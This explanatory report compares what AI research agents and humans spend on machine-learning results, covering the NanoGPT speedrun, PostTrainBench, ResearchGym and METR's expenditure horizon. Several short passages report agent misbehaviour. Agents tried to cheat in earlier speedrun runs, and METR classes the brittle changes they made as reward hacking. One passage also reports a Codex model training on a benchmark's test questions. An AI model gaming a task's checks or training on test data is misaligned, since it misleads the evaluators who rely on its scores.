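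The remedy that worked was a harness that made agents plan their experiments and then ran the plan. Before starting any job, the agent writes down the options it is comparing, the rule for choosing between them, and every job the decision might need, with an estimate of how long each will take. It marks the jobs that could rule out an option with the least compute. A program then starts those checks first, gives priority to long jobs, and holds back each option's remaining jobs until it has passed its checks. The program calls the agent back only when a result requires judgement.

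Sonnet 5.5 used this harness on the task about compression methods, which reduce the memory a language model needs while it reads a long text. A method qualifies if its accuracy stays within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every test. After half an hour, one method had scored 59.96 on a short test, 2.46 points below the uncompressed model's 62.42, and the agent rejected it within seconds. The program stopped one of the method's remaining evaluations and cancelled two more, including the one that would have taken 8.1 hours. The agent rejected six methods this way in the first half hour and finished in 4.5 hours. Without the harness, the same model had run all 40 evaluations and taken 9.7 hours.

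For each model, Pakhomov and colleagues added up the time it typically took beyond the careful schedule on each task. The harness removed about 90 per cent of this excess with three Claude models. With OpenAI's models it removed less, 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 48 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran only four of the tasks.

For the Claude models, tokens for a typical run with the harness cost between $0.17 and about $15. These runs saved between 1.2 and 57 GPU-hours on all but one combination of model and task. Astra's tokens cost between about $18 and $183 a run. At $3 per GPU-hour, even the largest saving among the Claude models would be worth $171, so an expensive model's tokens can cost more than the GPU time they save.

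The harness also failed in two ways. When looking for the best of three optimisers, an agent could stop as soon as the statistical evidence was strong enough, but only if its plan included a test partway through. Opus 5.5 included one in 15 of 16 plans, Sonnet 5.5 in 12 of 16, and Haiku 5.5 in none. On the eight-GPU table, every plan underestimated the length of the longest job relative to the others, and the program usually started that job too late. The program contributed to this second failure because its method of correcting the agents' guesses sometimes made them worse.

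All the jobs in ComputeWise existed before the agent began, and each used one GPU. An agent doing open-ended research can't list all its experiments in advance because it has to invent them as it goes. The researchers also adjusted the harness on the same nine tasks they used to test it, so it may save less on new tasks.

### Missing ability or poor elicitation?

The budget an evaluator reports can be much larger than the amount that contributes to the result. In simple terms,

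useful budget = allotted budget × share spent × share of spending that was needed

Suppose an agent is allowed 100 GPU-hours and uses 40, but needs only half of those for its answer, so its useful budget is 20 GPU-hours. If it stopped because it thought it had finished, raising the allowance to 200 would change nothing. If it had used all 100 and was still making progress, a larger allowance would probably help, but so would wasting less of the existing one. Better planning can sometimes make a higher limit unnecessary, as with the PostTrainBench job that was too long for its ten-hour limit.

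Whether such failures count as missing ability depends partly on what it takes to fix them. If a general change to the harness fixes them without giving the agent any knowledge of the task, the model had the ability and the original harness failed to elicit it. Most of the waste in ComputeWise seems to be of this kind. Sonnet 5.5 could recognise a failed method as soon as it saw the relevant numbers, but without help it didn't organise its work to see them early.

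The harness can't supply every judgement an agent lacks. Haiku 5.5 never planned an early statistical test, while Opus 5.5 nearly always did in the same harness. This looks like a difference in ability. But a program can fit jobs onto GPUs for any model. In an earlier version of the harness, agents followed written instructions by hand. This worked as well as the program when there was one option to reject early, but less well when there were 40 jobs to arrange.

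The CRUX results point more towards a lack of ability. The team wrote rules about exploration, gave the agents reviewers, and asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after the early runs, but the agents still settled on an approach too soon. When the Codex harness kept restarting GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent all its credit but still made no original contribution.

This evidence comes from only five runs, including the early ones without reasoning. A fault in OpenClaw also reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working record each time. Kirgis and colleagues don't think this changed the results. Before the experiments, they asked 12 collaborators whether a stronger harness might help if an agent failed to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The core team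 also acknowledges that its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could affect how they interpret the failures.

A reader commenting on the essay by AI as Normal Technology argues that the harness is to blame, because budgeting time and API credit, and deciding when work is good enough, look like functions of the whole system rather than of the model alone. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports this for budgeting, because a simple loop was enough to keep an agent working, although the model had also changed. The claim about judging quality has less support, because the AI reviewers in the harness repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, and the agents still didn't find a better approach.

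A company deciding whether to use an agent pays for idle GPUs whether the cause is poor scheduling or poor research judgement, so the cause matters little to it. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with a better setup has to separate the two. ComputeWise's harness is free to download, so a developer could remove much of the scheduling waste without training a better model. Nobody has yet shown a harness that corrects much of the poor research judgement described in the CRUX papers.

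## What did the human result cost, counting everything that led to it?

To judge whether an agent's budget is fair, we need to know what people spent on the result it has to match, and the published cost may be only a small part of that. An evaluator can count the human cost in four ways, each of which includes everything in the one before:

- the final successful run and the work that went directly into it
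- the failed experiments as well
- the whole project, including time spent thinking and help from colleagues
- the whole project and its upstream research, meaning earlier work by other people on which the result depends

The human cost of a record in the NanoGPT speedrun depends greatly on which hours are counted. In July 2026, METR published interviews with two prolific contributors to the contest. Record 34, which made training 0.7 per cent faster, took about 25 hours. About 20 of those were spent studying the model and trying ideas, most of which failed, and up to five were spent tuning the idea that worked. One of the contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. He set 18 records, so this comes to about 28 hours a record. The table adds that average to the hours for record 34 and prices every hour at $150, the wage METR assumes.

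| What the evaluator counts | Hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the idea that succeeded | 5 | $750 |
| Failed ideas as well | 25 | $3,750 |
| Background thinking as well | 53 | $7,950 |
| Upstream research as well | unknown | unknown |

GPUs cost little by comparison. The contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on them in total, or about $170 a record.

A $750 budget would cover the cost of the person's successful work but leave the agent nothing for finding the idea. A $3,750 budget would also cover the cost of the person's failed attempts. If the agent still didn't match the record, an evaluator couldn't conclude that it was less efficient than the person, because the person may have used twice that amount.

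For the two budgets to be comparable, the agent's should count the same kinds of costs as the human's. If the human cost includes failed ideas, the agent's cost should include the runs its developers threw away, which the $11,800 figure for Athanor leaves out. If the human cost includes colleagues' help, the agent's cost should also include the time of the people who supervise it, such as the Prime Intellect staff who stepped in about 100 times during their NanoGPT runs.

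### How much compute goes on work other than the final run

AI companies' spending gives a rough idea of how much is left out by counting only the cost of a final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

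Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their own estimates of the cost of training each company's released models. They allowed for a one-quarter delay between paying for the compute and releasing a model.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Total cost as a multiple of final runs |
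|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

An evaluator who knows only the cost of a company's final runs would have to multiply it by four to ten to estimate the full compute bill, and then add salaries. The multiple is an average for a whole company, and some of the experiments may have been for models that were released later or not at all, so it could be quite different for a single model. But the simulation paper *IADR* also reported a total about ten times the cost of its listed runs, for a single project.

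MiniMax's multiple is the least certain. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training costs, and Denain and Wu estimate that training it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs drops to about 12 per cent. This share is a lower bound, because they couldn't also remove Hailuo's research spending from the total.

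These figures are in dollars and don't show how many calculations the GPUs performed. Research tends to use GPUs less fully than a final training run, because experiments crash, need debugging or leave gaps between jobs. Suppose a company spends $90 on research with its GPUs at 15 per cent of their top speed, and $10 on a final run at 30 per cent. The final run takes 10 per cent of the money but performs 18 per cent of the calculations. Dollars are still the better unit for setting an agent's budget, because the agent also has to pay for GPUs it leaves idle.

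### What the NanoGPT records cost

METR has estimated how much human work went into the whole speedrun. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 people set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 1.5 minutes. The two contributors METR interviewed reported that six of their records took between 5 and 40 hours each, and 142 hours in total. Those six records gave a combined speedup of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours of work for each 1 per cent.

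METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed for each of the other records. METR gave it the code changes, timing logs and contributors' discussion, and it estimated the hours for research, coding and experiments separately. Its estimates averaged 13 hours a record and 10 hours for each 1 per cent.

For the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates totalled only about 90 hours, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 142/90, or 1.58. This raised the average to about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The corrected total for the contest is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

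From about record 19 onwards, contributors reduced the training time by 57 per cent, which is equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent of the remaining time. They spent roughly $200,000 of the $250,000 on this part of the contest, so each 1 per cent cut cost about $2,400.

The correction is based on only six records, and the model's estimates for individual records were often far off. For record 46, which involved a lot of reading, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62 for the correction factor, which puts the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours, or $170,000 to $410,000.

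METR's estimate includes the failed ideas behind successful records but excludes GPU time, background thinking and upstream research. Excluding GPU time makes little difference, because each of the two contributors used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth across all their records, probably less than 15 per cent of the value of their labour.

Background thinking could matter much more. At 28 hours a record, it would more than double the six records' average of 24 hours and raise the cost of each 1 per cent to about $4,700. But 500 hours is more than 60 eight-hour days, and METR's main text describes the same kind of work as "several days across a year". Five working days would add only about two hours a record. Some of this time also went on conversations that may have helped other contributors, so it may be wrong to count all of it towards one person's records.

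The estimate leaves out people who tried and never set a record, and METR accepts that this makes the total too low. METR is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 per cent of the speedup, which suggests that a few very active people did most of the useful work. But that share doesn't measure how many hours others spent on failed attempts.

### Cheap early records and expensive later ones

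Before record 19, each 1 per cent cost only about $200. METR explains this with an earlier note, from April 2026, on where the speedrun's ideas came from. With help from Claude Code, METR sorted the first 77 records by whether contributors had imported the ideas from a paper or software library, adapted them with significant changes, or invented them during the speedrun.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
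|---|---|---|
| Imported | switching to the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | a pattern of connections from U-net, an older kind of network | 3.0 times |
| Invented | Muon, an optimiser | 1.6 times |

The three speedups multiply to roughly the total of 31. If progress is counted in successive 1 per cent cuts to training time, imported ideas account for more than half of it. Record 12 made training 30 per cent faster, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch software. FlexAttention's developers had done most of the difficult work, and METR's estimate doesn't include their hours.

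Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. In its July note, METR describes most records since January 2025 as original, which is consistent with a one-third share of inventions only if adapted ideas also count as original. The cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent therefore still leaves out some upstream research.

An evaluator who starts an agent at an early record should expect it to progress cheaply, because people did. Ten cuts of 1 per cent to the record cost people about $2,000 early in the contest and $25,000 later. If the budget were based on the later rate, an agent starting near the beginning would have more than ten times what people needed.

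METR also reports that an imported idea took about 2 hours of labour for each 1 per cent, and that an invented one took about 8 times as much. These figures are estimates by Claude Opus 4.6. The model could see how each record had been classified, and METR had told it that inventions require more exploration than imports, which may explain some of the eightfold difference.

The interviews don't show the same difference. Three of the six records drew on published research, and they took 61 hours for a combined gain of 3.6 per cent, or about 17 hours per 1 per cent. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2 per cent, or about 13 hours per 1 per cent. Six records are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a published idea can still take a lot of time to use. Record 38 was imported directly from a paper, and its contributor spent about 16 hours on it, almost entirely on tuning, for a gain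 of 0.3 per cent.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours against a company's post-training

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small model, then compares the result with the assistant version released by that model's developer. Rank and colleagues say that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. Even 1,000 GPU-hours would be 100 times the agent's budget, without counting the developer's failed experiments or staff.

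The overall score is a weighted average over seven tests. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (developers' score − raw model's score)

so tests on which the developers gained fewer points count for more. The table shows averages across the four small models. The scores for Claude Opus 4.8 come from *TrainExplorer*, which followed the same protocol.

| Test | Raw models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developers' versions |
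|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 36.1 | 70.2 |
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 47.1 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Short programming problems | 12.8 | 24.7 | 47.3 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 32.9 | 51.1 |

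Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score in the first version of the paper, in March 2026. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Rank and colleagues reported a higher score for the best agent, 27.9. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9, closing about 58 per cent of the gap between the raw models and the developers' versions, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.6.

The second half of the gap is probably harder to close than the first. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, because raw models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and a little training fixes this. Showing the raw models a few solved examples, without any training, raised their average from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues think that to approach 50, an agent would probably need to use reinforcement learning, train its model on a stronger model's outputs, or invent something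 new.

The agents didn't use all of the small budget they had. According to Becker's post on adequate labour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher, perhaps partly because better models keep working for longer.

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Raising the limit to match the developers' time would have done little for these agents without a harness that kept them working.

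Later agents made good use of a far larger budget in the Athanor campaign, but they also ran on a newer model than any in the table, so their success may be only partly due to the budget.

Agents have much less compute than developers on PostTrainBench, but their goal is narrower. A developer has to build one assistant for conversation, programming, several languages and safe behaviour, while an agent can train a separate model for each test. This helped GPT-5.1 Codex Max train Google's Gemma model to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to score 91 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the official version.

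Such wins show that an agent can train a model for a single clear target on about $30 of GPU time, but not that it could build a comparable assistant for that money. The 89 per cent is also in some doubt, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used this test's questions for training, which the public dataset had labelled as training data. Rank and colleagues say the benchmark's automatic check for cheating can miss cases.

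### ResearchGym: one day against a published method

ResearchGym gives agents a closer match to the final experiments, which fit on one modest GPU. Garikaparthi and colleagues removed each paper's new method but left its data, tests and older methods in place. The tasks include training a model on new categories without losing the old ones, matching images to text, and explaining predictions about time series. The five tasks contain 39 subtasks, usually the same problem on different datasets.

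The agent running on GPT-5 had $10 and 12 hours for each of its three attempts at a task, and the best attempt got another $10 and 12 hours. Claude Code and Codex had $20 and 24 hours from the start. The papers' authors had no such limits.

The choice of papers also favours the human side. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out for presentations or other recognition. Many other projects must have produced weaker results or nothing at all, and the comparison leaves out their cost. An agent's average attempt is therefore measured against some of the year's most successful human projects.

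The published scores are for models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the best agents perform now. A score of 1.0 means the agent matched the paper.

| Agent | Average score | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the benchmark's own harness | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex | 0.62 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 0.24 | not reported |

An agent can score high on this scale without achieving anything new. On the task about learning new categories, the GPT-5 agent's best attempt scored 0.94, but resubmitting the best older method in the starting code would have scored almost 0.99. Only one of the agent's 15 attempts beat the method it had started with.

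That attempt was on the time-series task, and it also beat the published method, with a combined score of 1.07. On one of the task's two measures of success, the agent scored 0.589, well above the paper's 0.463. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the starting code's 0.573, so the result doesn't show that the agent's method was better overall.

The $10 limit does not seem to explain the other failures. The GPT-5 agent spent only $4.31 on average on the main part of each task, and its progress usually stopped after about nine hours. The extra $10 and 12 hours went mostly on repeated attempts and did not improve the results.

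Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent the main idea of the published method, which it would otherwise have had to discover. With this hint, it averaged 0.53 with one attempt per task. On a task about processing materials science texts, its score rose from a previous best of 0.49 to 0.83, which was still below the score of the starting code's method. On another task, the agent understood the idea but scored 0.02 because its program never produced the artificial training data that the method needed.

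The human authors had to pay for the work of finding these ideas, while the agent was given them. The agent still fell short because it had trouble carrying them out, so the uneven budgets were probably not the main reason for the gap with this agent. A newer agent that can carry out experiments reliably would gain more from a larger budget or a hint, so the difference in spending would matter more.

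### Should the human cost include upstream research?

The argument against including the cost of upstream research is that agents use that research too. Their models were trained on published papers, and agents on both benchmarks can search the web for more. If a person and an agent both build on a paper that neither paid for, adding its cost only to the human side would make the agent look cheaper for no good reason.

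It is also unclear how much to add, because many results share the same upstream research. If a paper cost $300,000 and 100 later projects use it, splitting the cost equally adds $3,000 to each project, while charging it all to one project adds $300,000. Nobody knows in advance how many projects will use a paper. The speedrun has also become upstream research, since the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Some of the $250,000 that METR estimates for the speedrun therefore paid for research used in those models.

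A company deciding whether to pay a person or an agent for its next improvement needs to compare only the additional costs, because it can use the published papers either way.

Forecasters have more reason to count upstream research. To take over AI research, agents will need to supply the ideas that people now find in papers. An agent that matched the early speedrun rate of $200 for each 1 per cent by applying known techniques would show that it can find and use existing work cheaply. It would give little evidence about how the agent would perform once those techniques ran out, by which point people were paying about $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

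Denain and Wu consider the same effect among companies. A company behind the leaders can use publications, rumours and the behaviour of rival models to learn which ideas are worth trying, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as expected, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion because they have only three companies to compare and the margins of error are wide.

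An agent can also draw on work that wasn't available to the people it competes with. Someone who set a speedrun record in 2024 couldn't have read about the 2025 records, but a model trained in 2026 may remember them, as METR found when it started agents from record 12. Garikaparthi and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing papers from 2025, limiting web searches to material from before October 2024 and blocking 160 web addresses linked to the papers. Blocking websites isn't enough with a newer model, because its training data may include the published method.

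The fairest approach is to leave upstream costs out of both budgets, give both sides the same starting knowledge as far as possible, and judge separately how much of the result is new. METR judged the novelty of four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a person. It found that all four used imported or adapted ideas and that none was especially deep. Four recent human records picked at random might look much the same, so this isn't strong evidence that agents are less inventive than people. It also doesn't show that the agents were cheaper, because their developers haven't said how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed.

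## How can agents and humans be compared at equal cost?

Because human work on the speedrun costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent cut in training time, agents can be compared with people by money instead of hours. Comparing them at equal time ignores the cost of an hour, which differs between people and agents and from one model to the next. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, agents become less competitive with people even as their time horizons rise.

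In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. Let *H*(*x*) be the improvement people make to something by spending *x* dollars on it, and *A*(*x*) the improvement an agent makes from the same starting point with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the value of *x* above zero at which

*A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*)

The agent makes more progress than people on budgets smaller than this, and less on larger ones. The definition excludes zero because neither makes progress without spending, so the two curves always meet there. In a later note, METR defines the horizon more generally as the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people, and advises counting every cost in *x*, including experiments as well as tokens or wages.

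The horizon is finite only if people eventually catch up with agents as budgets grow, which requires agents' returns to fall faster than people's. METR saw this pattern in RE-Bench and PaperBench, where agents led at first and then stopped improving. If the performance curves for agents and people rise at nearly the same rate, a small error in either one can greatly change the budget at which they cross.

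### Why a second run adds so little

If an agent can do more than a person with $1,000, it seems that a company could run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this doesn't work. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick them slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the low apples, which make up a share λ of the total. After spending *x*_H on people and *x*_A on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

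λ × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which people and agents find the remaining apples within their reach. Spending on agents appears only in the part for the low apples, so no amount of it brings down the high ones.

In this invented example, the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and, per dollar, finds them ten times as fast as a person (*r*_A is 1 and *r*_H is 0.1 per $1,000).

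| Spending | Apples picked by a person alone | Apples picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 34.6% |
| $5,000 | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| $10,000 | 63.2% | 40.0% |
| $20,000 | 86.5% | 40.0% |

The agent and the person have each picked just under 40 per cent of the apples at the expenditure horizon, which is about $5,070. A second agent that continued from there with another $5,070 would add only about 0.25 percentage points, because hardly any low apples are left. A person who took over from the first agent with the same money would add 24 points.

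In this model, earlier work by agents shortens the horizon, but earlier work by people doesn't change it, because people pick high and low apples at the same rate and so leave the mix on the tree the same. If an agent of the same kind has already spent $500 on the tree, the next agent's horizon falls from $5,070 to about $3,240. After $2,000 of earlier agent spending, the horizon is zero, so a person is the better choice from the first dollar.

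The model simplifies a lot. It assumes a fixed number of apples, although Cunningham and Shetty say that in practice each human discovery makes new discoveries by agents possible. It also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, and ignores the scarcity of compute for experiments. But the general idea only requires that there are some improvements an agent can't make, and METR says its measure doesn't depend on taking the model literally.

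### What agents achieved with $10,000

METR tried out the measure by running six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had one run with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 over five days. METR used the harness to encourage agents to keep going, because they often declared the work finished before trying very hard. It also advised them to test new ideas with a few timings and confirm the promising ones with eight.

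In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost, so an agent that used its whole budget usually spent only $1,000 to $3,000 on tokens.

Because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, METR moved the timer and the final test into files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the small language model was untrained when the timer started. After each run, METR took at least 40 more timings of every version reported as progress and of the three best versions from each $500 of spending.

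With these new timings, all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, people would achieve a speedup of

$3,300 / $2,500 = 1.32 per cent

with the same money, so this is also what the agent had gained by then. Its final version was about 1.5 per cent faster than record 78. The rest of its budget, up to $6,700, had therefore bought less than 0.2 points. People would need about $3,750 for a 1.5 per cent speedup, well under half of what a full run costs. GPT-5.5's horizon of $2,300 corresponds to 0.92 per cent, and its final gain was about 1 per cent.

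At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. A few months earlier, Cunningham and Shetty had guessed from reports of agents' work on optimisation problems that an agent's contribution was worth more than that, about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

Earlier AI contributions to the speedrun were about the same size. *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system built for scientific discovery, reports that the system cut the record by 1.6 per cent, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. It also reports cuts of 1.3 per cent by a system called Hiverge and 0.9 per cent by one called Locus. The developers of these systems haven't disclosed what they spent, so we can't calculate an expenditure horizon for any of them.

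METR ran each model only once, so the gap of about 0.4 points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at their horizons could be partly luck. The error bands on METR's curves show the noise in the timings but not how much results vary between runs of the same model, which repeated timing can't measure.

### Which changes would the speedrun accept?

The human rate comes from records that the speedrun's maintainer accepted, so a fair comparison should apply the same standard to agents. METR asked the maintainer to review the main changes from its two best runs. Several of these changes alter the attention window, which is how far back in a text the model's attention reaches.

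| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fix for random out-of-memory errors | about 0% | Reject: no impact |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the target is reached | 0.55% | Reject: brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share for the last stage | 0.6 to 0.8% | Accept: good |
| Opus 4.8 | Longer attention window in the extra steps at the end | 0.1% | Accept: less general |
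| Opus 4.8 | Smaller short attention window in the last main stage | about 0.6% | Accept: less general |
| GPT-5.5 | More extra steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Accept: less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over time for the final test | 0.5% | Accept: good |
| GPT-5.5 | No updates to some small groups of weights in the last 40 or so steps | 0.1 to 0.2% | Accept: less general |
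| GPT-5.5 | No updates to some large layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject: brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Accept: good |

The maintainer would accept seven of the ten changes. METR estimates that these account for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's confirmed speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The acceptable gains are therefore about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, which would cost roughly $2,250 and $1,250 if people produced them. The gains in the table add up to more than the confirmed totals because METR took the table's figures from scores recorded during the runs.

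A brittle change works for this exact target and little else. METR sees such changes as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the task was meant to measure. The maintainer was less critical and thought some of the techniques were reasonable but tuned too closely to the target.

The maintainer liked the faster data loading best. GPT-5.5 found it by studying the step times in its training logs, and METR says that people often make improvements of this kind. The maintainer described most of the other work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which combined the same few settings in different ways. Opus 4.8 tested dozens more settings after the last change it kept.

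### How much depends on the human rate

METR's $2,500 rate comes from two interviews and a language model's estimates of working time, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. METR recalculated the horizons at a much lower and a much higher rate. Dividing each horizon by its rate gives the speedup at which the curves cross, shown in brackets.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
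|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

METR argues that an error in the human rate should distort the dollar figures much more than the speedups. The table supports this only above $2,500. Between $2,500 and $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples while the speedup barely changes, because the model's curve is nearly flat in that range. Between $1,000 and $2,500, however, the speedup rises elevenfold.

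Horizons are so short at the low rate because people overtake the agents almost immediately. At $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, $120 pays for 32 H100s for at most an hour and a half, even if nothing is spent on tokens, and an agent has hardly begun its experiments by then.

METR also says that the ranking of the models is roughly preserved. In the cheapest case, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Opus 4.8, but only by $40, or 0.04 points of speedup, which may not be meaningful. Rankings did change with the budget in *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark that gave six models the same tasks in optimising the software infrastructure that AI runs on. With a quarter of the time budget, OpenAI's Astra led with an average ranking score of 84.0, against 79.2 for a Claude model. With half the budget, the Claude model led by 89.6 to 80.0.

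At the highest rate, Opus 4.8's horizon is $14,400. This is above METR's $10,000 limit for a run, so the figure apparently assumes that the curve would have stayed flat beyond that limit.

Opus 4.8's horizon is uncertain even within the range of human rates that METR's own evidence supports. At a rate of $1,600, near the bottom of that range, the horizon is between $120 and $2,100. Counting one contributor's 500 hours of background thinking raises the rate to about $4,700 and the horizon to between $6,200 and $6,800.

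### GPU costs and a wasteful harness

METR's comparison also includes GPU time in the agents' costs but not in the human costs. METR left it out because the contributors it interviewed had spent so little on GPUs. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Adding 15 per cent to the human rate to cover GPUs, which is probably too much, would raise Opus 4.8's horizon only to about $3,800 to $4,100.

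An agent that used its full budget spent at least $7,000 on GPU time for experiments, more than twice what one contributor spent on 18 records. METR thinks much of this cost came from its harness, which gave agents constant access to 32 GPUs, and expects that a better harness would achieve the same speedup for far less money.

But METR argues that lower costs wouldn't change the horizon much, and the figures for Opus 4.8 support this. People would have matched its final 1.5 per cent by spending $3,750, so even if its whole run had been free, the horizon could have risen by no more than $450.

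This argument assumes that a better harness would let agents make the same discoveries more cheaply, but not new ones. METR thinks a better harness is unlikely to raise the maximum agents can achieve, but didn't test this. Its informal impression from earlier runs was that agents became slightly more ambitious once they could run experiments in parallel, so the harness may affect what they find as well as what they spend.

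An agent's result also depends on how it divides its budget between runs. *A*(*x*) should be the best result the agent can get with *x* dollars, but METR measured it with one long run per model. *Infrathon* compared one long run with the best of several shorter runs that used the same total number of GPU-hours. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Claude did better with short runs on three of them, so a single long run can understate what a model could achieve with a given budget.

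GPU costs also help explain why other comparisons favour agents more. Redwood Research estimates that when leading models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon (tasks they get right half the time), their inference costs are roughly 3 per cent of what people would cost. On the speedrun, Opus 4.8 reached its first 1.32 per cent at the same total cost as people. If tokens made up 10 to 30 per cent of that total, as in most of the runs, its inference cost was 10 to 30 per cent of the human cost. That is still well above 3 per cent, probably because the speedrun's remaining improvements are harder for agents to find than a solution to a typical software task.

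### What the agents already knew

METR had first tried starting agents from record 12, set in November 2024, when training still took five minutes. The agents already knew some of the later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention any records, but its changes closely resembled those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR discarded these runs because the agents would probably have done much worse without that knowledge.

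Starting from record 78 avoids most of the problem. Of the six models, only Opus 4.8 was trained on data from after that record, and it showed no knowledge of later records when METR asked. A model may still use something it can't recall on request, but Opus 4.8's final time was slower than the human record in July.

The later start has its own drawback, because AI systems had already improved the code, and at least four earlier records credit an AI system. In the apple-picking model, this leaves fewer low apples and shortens the horizon. METR accepts that its agents would probably have achieved more with code that only people had optimised. An older starting point would avoid earlier agents' work but increase the risk that the model remembers later records.

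METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun. It is inconsistent about how such training would distort the results, saying in one place that the horizon would be too short and in another that the agent's early progress would look too good. It suggests measuring the horizon on several hard problems to reduce the risk of distortion.

### When should a company stop paying the agent?

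A company that spends up to the expenditure horizon gets no more from the agent than it would have got from people. It should stop earlier, as soon as the next dollar would buy more progress from a person. On a chart, this is the point where the agent's curve has the same slope as the human one. METR calls it the point of tangency because, if we slide the human curve to the right until it just touches the agent's, they meet there.

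METR's alternative measure, the cost saving, is the amount that the agent has saved by that point:

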